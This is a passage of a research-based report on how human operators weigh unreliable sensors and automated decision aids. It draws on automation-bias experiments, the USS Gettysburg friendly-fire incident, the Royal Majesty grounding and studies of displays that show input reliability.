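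For a person with a d′ of 2, roughly the level of the participants in the 2017 experiments, the formula for team sensitivity gives a best possible team d′ of 2.06 with the 60 per cent aid, 2.88 with the 85 per cent aid and 4.03 with the 96 per cent aid. A person who gives the 60 per cent aid little weight therefore loses almost nothing. Good performance with that aid is weak evidence that people can judge how much weight a source deserves, because a general reluctance to follow machines would give the same result.

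Johnson's image interpreters overvalued a source that was right 60 per cent of the time, while the Flinders participants handled such a source well, probably because they had other information to use. The Flinders participants could rely on their own view of the dots, which was better than the aid, whereas the interpreters had only the report. If so, an officer watching a radar screen with no view of the sea is closer to Johnson's men, and more at risk of overvaluing a poor source. The two studies also measured different things. Johnson's men stated odds that were much too high but nearly always chose the right urn, so a measure based on choices alone would have missed their mistake.

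The type of error an aid makes may matter less than earlier findings suggested. In a simulated baggage check in Bartlett's thesis, using an aid that was 95 per cent reliable, false alarms harmed people's performance no more than misses did.

### A map that runs ten seconds late

Stale data are harder to discount than random errors, because the reading was right once and may still be nearly right. Bryant and Smith (2011) tested this with a modified computer game in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, a report from Canada's defence research agency. Twenty-four staff and students each played a soldier guarding a checkpoint. Figures walked into view one at a time, and the player had to shoot enemies and spare friends. Each figure's weapon, uniform, walk and aim gave clues to its identity. Players could also call up a map that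 showed the positions of friendly soldiers as blue dots.

In the first experiment, subjects shot fewer friends and more enemies with a map that updated instantly than with no aid. A rifle-mounted IFF device, which lit up when the subject queried a friendly target, helped about as much.

The second experiment used only the map and had a new group of 24 subjects, who went through four blocks of trials. The map was instant in the first block. In the second it was ten seconds late, but the subjects didn't know this. In the third it was again ten seconds late, and the experimenters told them so. In the fourth it was instant again. Bryant and Smith discarded the data of one subject who did badly throughout.

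Subjects shot more than 90 per cent of the enemies in every block. But they shot significantly more friends when the map was late, and telling them about the delay made no detectable difference. Their sensitivity did not change significantly with the delay, but they became readier to shoot at any figure. When the map became instant again, the rate of friendly shootings returned to its earlier low level.

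We would expect even a perfectly rational subject to make more mistakes with a worse map. The warning's failure to help is more informative, because a subject who knew about the delay could have discounted the map and relied more on uniforms and weapons. With an instant map, every friend has a dot where he stands, so a figure without a dot must be an enemy. With a ten-second delay, a friend walking at 1.5 m per second is 15 m away from his dot. A missing dot is then almost as likely for a moving friend as for an enemy, so its likelihood ratio falls to nearly 1. Subjects who still treated a missing dot as a sign of an enemy would have shot more friends without missing more enemies, which is the pattern Bryant and Smith found.

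However, the evidence that the warning didn't help is weaker than it looks. Every subject used the late map without a warning before using it with one, so some may already have noticed the delay, and others may have carried habits into the next block. A comparison of 23 people could also miss a modest benefit. The second experiment didn't include a block without a map, so it can't show whether a late map is worse than none. The instructions also stressed the need to stop every enemy, because subjects in earlier trials had been overcautious. Other instructions might have led subjects to shoot fewer friendlies throughout.

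*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, an earlier study of friendly fire by infantry, also found that the harm from poor identification data fell on friends. The reliability of a rifle's identification device strongly affected how many friendly targets people shot, and the effect varied with visibility. Neither reliability nor visibility significantly affected how many threats they missed.

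### When one source colours trust in another

Most operators use several sources at once, and their opinion of one can affect their opinion of another. *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids* (Ross, 2008) studied this in a simulated search of an office building by ground robots. Participants looked for people and bombs with two decision aids. They relied more on the better aid, as they should, but the reliability of one aid biased how much they trusted and relied on the other.

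The size and direction of the bias depended on whether participants believed the aids were two people, two similar robots or two different robots. Participants were also less likely to accept a recommendation from a human teammate who had just made an obvious mistake than from a robot that had done the same.

Some spillover of distrust from one sensor to another is rational. In the earlier example, two sensors are each wrong 1 per cent of the time, and a tenth of their failures have a shared cause such as ice. If one is wrong, the chance that the other is also wrong rises from 1 per cent to about 11 per cent. A pilot who finds one vane frozen is therefore right to suspect the other. But a pilot who was equally suspicious of an instrument that works on a different principle would discount good evidence, so operators need to know which of their sources can fail together.

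People also judge a source by what it reports. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) showed online participants expected and surprising claims from sources of high or low credibility. For example, a nurse or a drug addict might recommend either drinking plenty of fluids or taking valium for a bad cough. Participants found claims more convincing when they came from credible sources, and they lowered their opinion of sources that made surprising claims.

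The researchers discuss a simple model in which this too can be rational. A reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable one's reports are as random as a coin toss. Suppose an operator thinks a sensor has a 50 per cent chance of being reliable, and it reports a fault that the operator had thought only 10 per cent likely. A reliable sensor would make that report 10 per cent of the time and an unreliable one 50 per cent of the time, so the chance that the sensor is reliable falls from 50 per cent to 17. The operator's estimate of the chance of a fault should still rise from 10 per cent to 25.

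An operator can mistakenly count the surprise of a report twice. If the operator first marks the sensor down to 17 per cent because the report was surprising, and then uses this lower figure to weigh the same report, the chance of a fault rises only to 13 per cent. On the A321 over Spain in 2014, the only working angle-of-attack sensor was the one with the surprising reading. An operator who counted the surprise twice would find such a sensor even harder to believe.

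Collins and colleagues consider another model in which a source can be worse than random, so its report counts as evidence for the opposite. This is the correct way to treat a sensor known to be right less than half the time. Treating a spoofed sensor this way is riskier, because the attacker chooses the false values and may mix in true ones to keep the operator guessing.

### Corroborating reports

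Agreement between independent sources is strong evidence. If three independent sensors are each right 80 per cent of the time, each has a likelihood ratio of 4, and three matching reports have a combined ratio of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the shared report is 98 per cent likely to be true. People generally give such agreement too little weight, according to *Evaluating testimony from multiple witnesses*, a study of lay people.

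The study also found that when less reliable but still credible witnesses backed up a highly reliable one, people sometimes valued the combined testimony less than the reliable witness's report alone. They understood that both reliability and the number of reports mattered, and went wrong only when they had to combine the two.

Suppose a radar that is right 90 per cent of the time identifies a boat as hostile, and a poor infrared camera that is right 60 per cent of the time agrees. The radar's likelihood ratio is 9 and the camera's is 1.5. Multiplying them gives 13.5, which raises the probability that the boat is hostile from 90 per cent to 93. Averaging the two reliabilities would instead lower it to 75 per cent. Averaging would produce the mistake the study describes, though the study doesn't establish that people do this.

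This counts against showing operators each source separately and leaving them to combine the reports. An officer who sees a good radar report beside a weak camera report might become less confident, even though the camera report slightly strengthens the evidence. Software would multiply the ratios correctly, but it would overstate the result if the sources shared a weakness, as with common-cause failure, and the designer had not allowed for it. An officer who undervalues agreement could then, by luck, end up closer to the truth.

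### From laboratory tasks to trained operators

Few participants in these experiments did anything like the work of a pilot or a watch officer. Johnson's soldiers came closest because they were trained to interpret evidence, but guessing the contents of urns doesn't draw on that training. Johnson wanted his findings confirmed in more realistic tasks. Bryant and Smith called their game a low-fidelity simulation and expected that weather, stress and other field conditions would weaken or otherwise alter many of the effects.

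In some respects the laboratory task is easier than real work. The participants at Flinders knew the aid's exact reliability, had nothing else to do, and found out after each decision whether they had been right. An operator rarely has a figure for the reliability of a radar in today's weather, and may never learn whether a doubtful track was real. Experience can make up for the missing figure, but only for faults that happen often enough to learn from. For example, a ship's officer sees radar clutter every week and probably discounts it well, while many pilots will never see a frozen angle-of-attack vane.

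Augenblick and colleagues also found overreaction to weak signals and underreaction to strong ones outside the laboratory, in betting and financial markets where people had money at stake and many presumably had experience. Trained operators therefore seem likely to make errors in the same direction. The size of their errors is much less certain, because it depends on the equipment, the training and whether operators have evidence of their own.

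A navy or an airline could measure this in its own crews at little cost by replaying recorded tracks whose true identity is known, stating the reliability of each source, and asking operators for the odds at each step. Comparing their answers with the correct odds would show whether they multiply by the reliability, as the image interpreters did, and for which sources that mistake is large enough to change a decision.

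## Do people notice an unreliable input without being told?

Johnson's image interpreters and the Flinders participants knew in advance how reliable their source was. At work, a fault usually appears without warning, among readings that look like the thousands of sound ones before it, and the operator has to notice it while doing other tasks. People are poor at this when software is also monitoring for problems, even if the correct readings are on the same screen.

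### Missed problems and wrongly followed advice

Automation bias covers both missing a problem because the automation didn't flag it and following the automation's advice when other evidence contradicts it. In *Automation*, the final report of a NASA-funded research programme, Skitka measured both errors in a simplified flying task.

Eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into the red. There were 100 of these events in all.

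Half the participants had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid might miss an event or give faulty advice, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The aid missed six events and gave wrong advice on six others. The table shows how many events of each kind the average participant handled properly.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
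|---|---|---|
| 88 with correct advice from the aid | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 at which the aid stayed silent | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with wrong advice from the aid | 2.1 | no advice to follow |

People with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to flag, while people without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. When the aid gave wrong advice, its users followed it 65 per cent of the time. Only one participant never followed the wrong advice, and 23 per cent followed it on all six occasions.

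Participants underrated the aid, believing on average that it announced 81 per cent of events when the true figure was 94 per cent. They still failed to look at the gauges when it was silent, so overestimating its reliability doesn't explain these results. An operator who tells an interviewer that a system is unreliable may therefore behave on watch as if it were perfect. Participants didn't put the attention they saved into flying either, since the aid didn't improve their tracking and they found the task just as hard as the others did.

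The aid still improved performance by the study's own scoring, raising the average total from 83.7 to 88.7 correct responses out of 100. Correct responses rose by about 11 on the ordinary events and fell by about 6 on the 12 events that the aid got wrong. The aid therefore does more harm than good if a mistake on one of those 12 is more than about 1.8 times as serious as a mistake on an ordinary event. That could easily be the case in a cockpit, where most of the ordinary events are routine.

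The participants were students, and the aid failed at 12 events in about an hour. Real equipment fails much less often, which probably makes the problem worse, because an operator who hasn't seen a failure for months has little reason to keep checking.

### Not looking, and looking without taking it in

Someone who follows wrong advice may not have looked at the gauge, may have looked without registering what it showed, or may have looked and decided to believe the advice instead. Skitka's first study can't separate these explanations because the gauges were visible throughout.

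In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), participants supervise the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. When one of nine possible faults occurs, an alarm comes on and an automated aid gives a diagnosis of the cause. The participant can order a repair at once or check the diagnosis first. Each reading stays hidden until the participant clicks on its tank, flow meter or graph, and then appears for ten seconds. Most diagnoses take two to four readings to check, so a log of the clicks shows whether the participant did enough to catch a mistake.

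In two earlier studies with this kind of task, 21 and 75 per cent of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Those who did generally hadn't opened all the readings they needed. Only a minority of the participants who had opened them made the error. The main problem in those studies therefore seems to have been that participants didn't look at all the necessary readings.

Manzey and colleagues also found, in their own experiments, that some people actively discounted the readings that contradicted the aid. Others opened the readings without taking in the contradiction, which the researchers compare to "looking but not seeing". Suppose the aid reports a leaking oxygen valve when the real fault is a sensor. One operator checks the tank reading and orders the repair without opening the flow meter. Another opens both readings, sees that the flow is normal and decides the meter must be broken.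 A third opens both but can't say a minute later what the flow was. The last two leave identical click logs, so an investigator would have to ask them what they saw.

These three operators need different help. A rule requiring operators to open every relevant reading before ordering a repair would help only the first. The second needs a better idea of how often the meter and the aid fail. The third might do better if the screen showed the expected flow beside the measured one, so that the mismatch was hard to overlook.

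The first experiment, with 56 engineering students, tested whether people check less when a machine does more for them. One version of the aid only diagnosed the fault, one also listed the necessary actions, and one carried out those actions after the student confirmed them. All three improved performance and reduced workload compared with working by hand, but automation bias appeared regardless of how much the aid did. Students with the most automated version also had trouble when they had to take over manually. Limiting software to a diagnosis and leaving the decision to a person is therefore a weak safeguard if the person doesn't check the diagnosis.

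Earlier evidence is mixed. In a study by Sarter and Schroeder, which Manzey and colleagues summarise, aids that identified the type of ice on an aircraft improved pilots' decisions when the aids were right. When the aids were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, mainly because they followed the aid even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. This effect was stronger when the aid also recommended what to do. The pilots' mistakes are harder to attribute to a failure to check, because pilots feel the aircraft's movements without having to open a reading.

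### The USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile hit one jet, and its two crew members ejected and survived. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet, which landed safely. The cruiser's crew had mistaken both jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. They had also targeted a third friendly jet but did not fire at it.

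The Navy released a heavily redacted version of its investigation in December 2025, and several news outlets have quoted it at length. A few hours before the shootdown, the carrier's strike group had made its first attack on Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis had retaliated sooner than the crews expected. A US official said the group had shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. The Gettysburg was responsible for the whole group's air defence.

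TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Air Force Times together describe trouble with four of the inputs that the crew relied on to tell friends from enemies:

| Input | What it contributes | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Link 16 data link | Friendly aircraft's own reports of their identity and position | Weeks of poor performance, and an outage of about three hours that evening |
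| IFF | Coded replies from friendly aircraft | Intermittent faults, including stale or missing replies and tracks that spiralled |
| The ship's main radar | Tracks of everything in range | Reduced coverage during a helicopter landing, until shortly before the shots |
| Radar on an E-2D early-warning aircraft | A second view from above | Unspecified problems |

Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) repeats a claim that the ship's identification systems broke down 11 times a day on average, but doesn't say which account of the report the claim comes from.

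Many people on board knew about the IFF problems. Several watchstanders, the sailors who staff the consoles, told investigators that the problems were frequent. But they hadn't properly reported them up the chain of command, and the information didn't reach everyone who needed it. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift took over in the ship's combat information centre while the jets were returning, and that the new operators didn't know the IFF was faulty.

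The two jets appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown" rather than "friendly". The investigation attributed the error partly to "expectation and false belief" that the data link and the identification friend or foe (IFF) system were working. The data link had apparently been back for about two hours by then, which may have encouraged that belief. Observers on the ship also thought all friendly aircraft had already landed.

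According to the investigation, "multiple data points" should have identified the jets as friendly. Around the time of the first shot, a legal officer on the strike group's staff saw that what the cruiser's crew were treating as a missile was marked with the blue symbols of friendly aircraft, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the strike group's watch still took almost five minutes to order a cease-fire. The cruiser fired its second missile about a minute after the first.

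Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* adds details that would be important if true. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers of this kind, wrote it months before the Navy published its report and doesn't name his sources. He says one operator on the Gettysburg received a valid IFF reply from the jet. The ship then cut part of its radar coverage so that the helicopter could land, and when the radar detected the jet again, an operator labelled it a missile. Eyer says another operator had recognised the jet by its radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button, but the message got stuck in the computer.

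If Eyer is right, operators noticed that the label was wrong, or at least had the evidence to notice, but the captain never heard from them. This fits the investigation's conclusion, quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting. They failed to provide what the Navy calls forceful backup, which means challenging a mistaken decision until someone responds.

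The Navy's summary emphasizes the people more than the equipment. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing causes: too little joint training between the cruiser and the rest of the group, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion across the group. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and hadn't taken part in planning the attack on Yemen. The investigation also found the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and said that fatigue-like physical and psychological factors may have made the watchstanders less aware of what was happening.

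The sensor faults and the human failures are hard to separate. A working IFF might have prevented harm that night despite the crew's poor coordination, and a better-coordinated crew might have known that the IFF was faulty and looked for other evidence. The Navy has since acted on both problems, with 15 training initiatives and more than $55 million to address faults in the ships' combat system, including an IFF software problem that other ships shared.

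### What a missing reply is worth

The belief that the IFF was working mattered because it changed what a missing reply implied. Suppose that 1 in 10 unidentified tracks heading for the ship is a missile and the rest are friendly jets, and that a working IFF gets a reply from 98 per cent of friendly jets and from no missiles. A missile is then 50 times as likely as a friendly jet to give no reply. Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 9 by 50 gives an 85 per cent probability that a track that doesn't reply is a missile.

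Suppose a faulty IFF lets only half the friendly replies through. The likelihood ratio of silence drops from 50 to 2, and the probability of a missile drops to 18 per cent. If no replies get through, silence is no evidence and the probability stays at 10 per cent. The operator sees the same blank space beside the track in all three cases.

Wrongly believing that the IFF is working is more dangerous when a second source is also silent. If the data link were as reliable as a working IFF and failed independently of it, silence from both would raise the probability of a missile to 99.6 per cent. But Eyer says that one computer program on the Gettysburg was holding up messages from both systems. If a single fault blocks both replies half the time, the second silence adds no information, and the probability stays at 18 per cent.

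Eyer also says that ships in such a situation have orders to shoot down anything not positively identified as friendly, and that the missile system blocks a shot only if the target returns a valid reply. Under those rules, a fault that suppresses replies removes a safeguard without anyone knowing. Giving a missing reply less weight when the IFF is doubtful would be safer for friendly pilots, but would also give a real missile more time to reach the ship.

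A similar-looking incident followed in March 2026, when Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US F-15Es during the campaign against Iran. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2026) attributes the losses to friendly fire. Laird, in *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense*, says operators mistook the jets for Iranian threats on a cluttered radar picture. That is a commentator's account rather than an official finding, so it is not yet clear whether a bad input was to blame.

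### The Royal Majesty

The officers of the cruise ship Royal Majesty had about 34 hours to notice their mistake, compared with minutes for the crew of the Gettysburg. The ship left Bermuda for Boston in June 1995 with about 1,500 people on board, and within an hour or so the cable to its satellite antenna came loose. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) 1997 accident report, the receiver then switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. The receiver gave a brief audible alarm and showed the letters "DR" in small type, but none of the officers noticed.

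Dead reckoning does not account for wind and current pushing a ship sideways. When the Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket the next evening, it was about 17 nautical miles off course, an average drift of only half a nautical mile per hour. The officers plotted the receiver's positions on the chart every hour, and the positions fell along the planned route because the autopilot was using them to follow it.

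The autopilot had a safeguard that compared the satellite position with its own dead reckoning. But the receiver had lost the satellite signal and was now doing the same calculation with data from the same compass and speed log, so the two positions agreed. This was an unusual common-cause failure because the two inputs became dependent only when one of them failed.

The ship also had a Loran-C receiver, which calculated positions from radio stations on land. If the drift was steady, comparing the two receivers every hour and investigating any gap of more than one nautical mile would have exposed the problem after two or three hours, more than a day before the grounding. The officers kept the Loran-C as a backup in case the satellite receiver failed, and they believed the satellite receiver was still working.

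In the last hours, the officers received evidence that didn't depend on either calculation. The chief officer looked for a buoy at the entrance to the shipping lanes and found a radar echo roughly where he expected one, but the echo came from a different buoy. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had. Lookouts reported lights that didn't belong on the route, and later pale water ahead. The NTSB's list of causes included the second officer's failure to act on these cues, overreliance on the automation, inadequate training by the company, and poor design of the equipment and procedures.

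For most of the voyage, nobody looked at an independent source. Near the end, the officers did look, but they interpreted what they saw to fit the position on the chart. They expected a buoy and took an echo for it, much as people expecting missiles mistook a returning jet for one.

### An independent reference

Both ships had at least one source that could have contradicted the mistaken picture. Such a reference is useful only if it is independent of the fault and the operator can quickly compare it with the doubtful input. On the Royal Majesty, the autopilot's dead reckoning was quick to compare but not independent. The Loran-C position was independent, but someone had to read off the coordinates and compare them by hand.

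A drone operator can use the camera as the reference. If a spoofer shifts the satellite-derived position, the map shows the drone in the wrong place while the camera still shows the ground beneath it. An operator who expects a road junction in the middle of the picture and sees a field has good reason to distrust the map. This works even when the false position drifts slowly enough to pass the gate, because the operator compares the map position with the camera view rather than checking the change since the last reading.

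Operators may miss a false position if the error is small. A camera pointing straight down from 100 m with a 60-degree field of view covers a strip of ground about 115 m wide. If the reported position is wrong by 50 m, a junction expected at the centre of the picture appears almost at the edge, which is easy to see. An error of 10 m moves the junction by less than a tenth of the picture's width. A camera tilted by 5 degrees without the operator's knowledge shifts the picture by about 9 m, so a small position error looks much like a poorly aligned camera. Over forest or open water, there may be no landmark to compare.

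Such a check also takes the operator's attention from the drone's task, and it can cause false alarms. An old map, a new building or a shadow could create a mismatch even when the satellite position is correct. An operator who switches off satellite positioning whenever the picture looks odd will catch most spoofing but will also discard many correct positions. A fair test of this skill therefore has to count false alarms as well as detections.

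### Checking habits and practice with failures

The life-support studies provide the most direct evidence for cross-checking, because most people who opened all the necessary readings rejected the wrong diagnosis. The studies don't prove that requiring checks would work equally well. People who check by choice may also be more careful in other ways, and someone who clicks through four readings only to satisfy a rule could easily fail to take in what they show.

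A check is more demanding if the operator has to predict the reading before opening it. For example, an operator who gets a diagnosis of a leaking oxygen valve could first decide whether the flow should be high or low, and then look. A reading that contradicted the diagnosis would then also contradict the operator's own prediction. This could plausibly keep operators from looking at a reading without taking it in, though Manzey and colleagues didn't test it.

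People check an aid more after they have seen it fail. In the earlier life-support studies, people who had never seen the aid fail, for example during training, were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without proper checks. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that a failure affected people more strongly than a period of reliable service did. Skitka's participants, by contrast, were told that the aid could be wrong but still followed most of its wrong advice. The tasks differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that instructors should make the equipment fail during practice as well as warn that it might.

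The kind of failure probably matters too. Many simulator exercises begin with an alarm, which teaches trainees to respond to alarms. To prepare for a failure like the Royal Majesty's, a trainee would need to practice with a position that drifts by half a nautical mile an hour without warning, on a voyage where most other things go well. But if every exercise contains a hidden fault, trainees will search for one as they never would at work, so instructors would have to include plenty of exercises with no fault.

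Training can also make people too suspicious. In Skitka's experiment, the aid added about 11 correct responses on the events it handled properly, and an operator who ignored it completely after one bad failure would lose all of them. The aim of training is to get operators to check the aid's advice against something else rather than reject it.

### Passing on known faults

Someone on the Gettysburg had noticed the faulty input before the new shift sat down, but the handover didn't pass this on to the new operators. A failure of handover should be easier to prevent than a failure of attention. If a crew writes down every doubtful sensor and reads the list aloud at each change of watch, the next operator doesn't have to discover the same fault under fire.

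The Lion Air crews of October 2018 had a similar problem, because the captain who landed in Jakarta left important symptoms out of his report. In both cases, people knew the missing facts and had no reason to hide them. They may have thought that the faults were common knowledge, or that a system that had recovered no longer needed mentioning.

A warning alone may not be enough, as with the late map in Bryant and Smith's checkpoint game. If a note says only "IFF intermittent", the operator has to work out what that implies during an attack. "IFF intermittent: no reply does not mean hostile, so confirm by radio" provides the conclusion and an action. Neither the Gettysburg case nor the experiments test this wording, but it removes a step that people seem to get wrong.

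### Time, and whether anyone speaks up

More time helps an operator who already suspects something. The Lufthansa crew over Spain could use the time they had because they knew early that the aircraft was behaving abnormally. On the Royal Majesty, 34 hours made no difference because nobody suspected a problem until shortly before the end, if at all. Suspicion alone isn't enough, because the co-pilots of Air France 447 realised within seconds that their speed readings were wrong and still didn't start the right procedure.

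A tighter deadline makes it more important that doubts reach the person who decides. Eyer says that someone on the carrier announced over the air-defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough to be heard above the other traffic. A crew can agree in advance on a short phrase that stops an engagement until someone has checked the target. The Navy already had a code word, "Bittersweet", for a possible friendly-fire incident, but according to Air Force Times, commanders saw the danger too late to use it. Training everyone, including junior sailors, to use it at the first doubt would take little effort. Using it that early would cause some unnecessary pauses, and the captain would have to be able to overrule it within seconds if a real missile were approaching.

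## Do displays of input quality improve decisions?

Displaying the quality of each input might help people who would otherwise miss a bad one. Experimenters have conveyed quality through brightness, spoken figures, pie charts and graded alarms. Their results look contradictory, partly because they measured different things. A display can change how much people trust a system, how closely their use of it follows its accuracy, or how often they decide correctly, and any of these can change without the others.

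Suppose an aid is right 90 per cent of the time in clear weather and 60 per cent in haze, and an officer working alone is right 75 per cent of the time in both. If half the cases occur in haze, an officer who always follows the aid or always ignores it is right 75 per cent of the time. With a display of the aid's current reliability, the officer could follow it in clear weather, decide alone in haze, and be right 82.5 per cent of the time. But an officer who reports less trust in haze and still follows the aid stays at 75 per cent. One who follows it 80 per cent of the time in clear weather and 60 per cent in haze has adjusted in the right direction, but is right only 76.5 per cent of the time. A researcher who measured only trust could call the display a success in the first case, and one who measured only use could do so in the second.

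### Marking reliable inputs by brightness

Montgomery and Sorkin (1996) came closest to testing a picture built from several inputs. In *Observer Sensitivity to Element Reliability in a Multielement Visual Display*, observers combined the readings of several display elements, some more reliable than others, into one judgement. They gave the more reliable elements only slightly more weight, and did best when the brightness of each element marked its reliability.

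A small adjustment to the weights can recover about half the sensitivity lost by treating all elements equally. Suppose half the elements have a standard deviation of 1 and the other half a standard deviation of 2, so that each good element deserves four times the weight of a poor one. An observer who weights them all equally reaches 80 per cent of the best possible sensitivity. Giving the good elements one and a half times the weight of the poor ones raises this to 89 per cent, as does ignoring the poor elements altogether. An operator who can't weigh inputs finely therefore loses little by dropping the clearly worse ones, provided they are marked correctly.

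Showing quality through brightness may work because it draws the eye to the better readings without requiring any calculation. It suits the separate readings behind an estimate better than tracks on a map, where a faint symbol can make a threat easy to miss.

### Telling soldiers how good an identification aid is

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, studied a single aid that worked much like IFF. In a simulation, 24 participants decided whether targets were hostile, with and without the aid. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, explains that the aid was always right when it identified a friend, but its other answer, "unknown", could mean a friend, an enemy or a neutral person. It was 67 per cent reliable in one condition and 80 per cent in another, and the experimenters told half the participants which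 level applied.

If 80 per cent of "unknown" targets are hostile, the odds are 4 to 1. At 67 per cent they are 2 to 1, so a soldier should want more evidence from a target's uniform or weapon before firing. Wang and colleagues measured how much evidence participants demanded, and found that reliance followed the aid's accuracy more closely among those who knew its reliability. This doesn't show that participants got better at telling friends from enemies, since someone can change how readily they shoot without seeing the difference any more clearly. Participants' reliance correlated with their trust in the aid's answers but not with their beliefs about its reliability.

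In *Beyond Identity*, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) then built the reliability figure into the display. They showed it as either a pie chart or a random mesh, a patch whose mix of elements conveyed the reliability, and placed it either together with the target's identity or apart from it. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when the two were together. Their decisions also improved with the mesh, which helped them tell targets apart better than the pie chart did. In a second experiment with briefly shown still scenes, the mesh's advantage over the pie chart appeared only when the aid was less reliable. The study mainly compared formats, so it is better evidence for how to show reliability than for how much soldiers gain from seeing it.

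### Which figure to show

Disclosing reliability doesn't always help. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), whose work Schuler reviews, told participants in a simulated flight task what share of real problems a monitoring aid detected (its hit rate). These participants performed no better than those in an earlier study who had not been given this information.

The hit rate may have been the wrong figure to disclose, because an operator who hears an alarm needs to know how often alarms are real. In Schuler's example, an aid has a hit rate of 80 per cent, but only 32 of its 56 alarms are real. Wang and colleagues told participants how far to believe the aid's answer. This could explain why their disclosure helped, although the tasks also differed.

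The format of the information also matters. In an experiment Schuler describes, 48 physicians had to work out how likely a patient was to have a disease after a positive test. They succeeded in 10 per cent of cases when the information was given as probabilities and in 46 per cent when it was given as counts of people. Operators may therefore find "32 of 56 alarms were real" easier to use than an equivalent set of percentages.

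Schuler then tested whether such information helps people who are also busy with another task. Participants kept a cursor on target while searching images for threats with an imperfect aid. Those who were told the aid's likely accuracy adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than those who weren't, but most of the adjustment came from seeing after each trial whether the aid had been right. Operators at sea often don't get that feedback, so a display might matter more there, but the experiment can't show whether it would.

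### Pilots and an icing aid

Operators can't judge from a fixed reliability figure whether to believe an aid at a given moment. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested continually updated information about an aid's confidence. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network to help them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw the confidence updates.

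The pilots with updated information had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice if that response wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. This is the strongest positive result because it covers how pilots judged the aid, how they used it and the outcome of the flight, and because the participants were experienced pilots doing something close to their normal work.

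It also contrasts with Bartlett and McCarley's dot-colour experiments, in which participants seem to have ignored a score that showed the strength of the aid's evidence. One possible reason is that the pilots could correct themselves. After acting, they felt how the aircraft responded and could use the confidence information to decide whether the aid had been mistaken. Participants in the dot experiments made only one choice about each image. If this difference explains the contrast, displays of input quality should help most when events unfold slowly enough for a crew to make a second decision.

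The aid in McGuirl and Sarter's study made a single diagnosis. The pilots could compare it with the aircraft's behaviour, but they didn't see separate quality values for several sensors.

### Graded alarms

Graded alarms, which add a middle level between on and off, are a simple kind of quality display. Wiczorek and Manzey point out in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014) that operators who get many false alarms from an on-off alarm may ignore it, which is dangerous, or check every alarm, which takes time from their other work. With a graded alarm, operators could respond at once to strong alarms and check only the weak ones.

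The idea goes back to *Likelihood Alarm Displays* (Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, 1988). Over about 8,000 trials in total, six students did a tracking task with a joystick while judging whether sets of four numbers came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" state. They received either an ordinary alarm or one with four levels of likelihood, on the screen or in a synthetic voice. The four-level alarm improved their judgments of the numbers, but only when tracking was difficult, and it did not improve their tracking. St. John and Manes (2002) found that graded visual information made people more accurate in a search task, but their participants had no second task to do at the same time.

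Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, did not find the benefit. They ran two experiments with twelve student pilots each. Each pilot steered a cursor with one hand, as a stand-in for flying, while watching a small traffic display for aircraft that would pass within three miles. A new aircraft appeared every ten seconds. The ordinary alert turned the display's border red or played the words "conflict conflict". The three-level version added an amber border or the words "traffic traffic" for aircraft passing at three or four miles, which were the hardest to judge.

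In the first experiment, the extra level did not affect how well pilots detected conflicts, but their tracking error was higher (282 against 265). Most of this increase came from the coloured version. In the second experiment, the extra level reduced accuracy when tracking was difficult, and the coloured version also slowed pilots' responses.

A look at how often each alert was right suggests why. These shares come from the numbers of events that Wickens and Colcombe list:

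| Alert | "Conflict" alerts that were real | "Traffic" alerts that were real conflicts | Silences that hid a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, two levels | 78% | – | 29% |
| First experiment, three levels | 81% | 48% | 28% |
| Second experiment, two levels | 72% | – | 18% |
| Second experiment, three levels | 71% | 50% | 14% |

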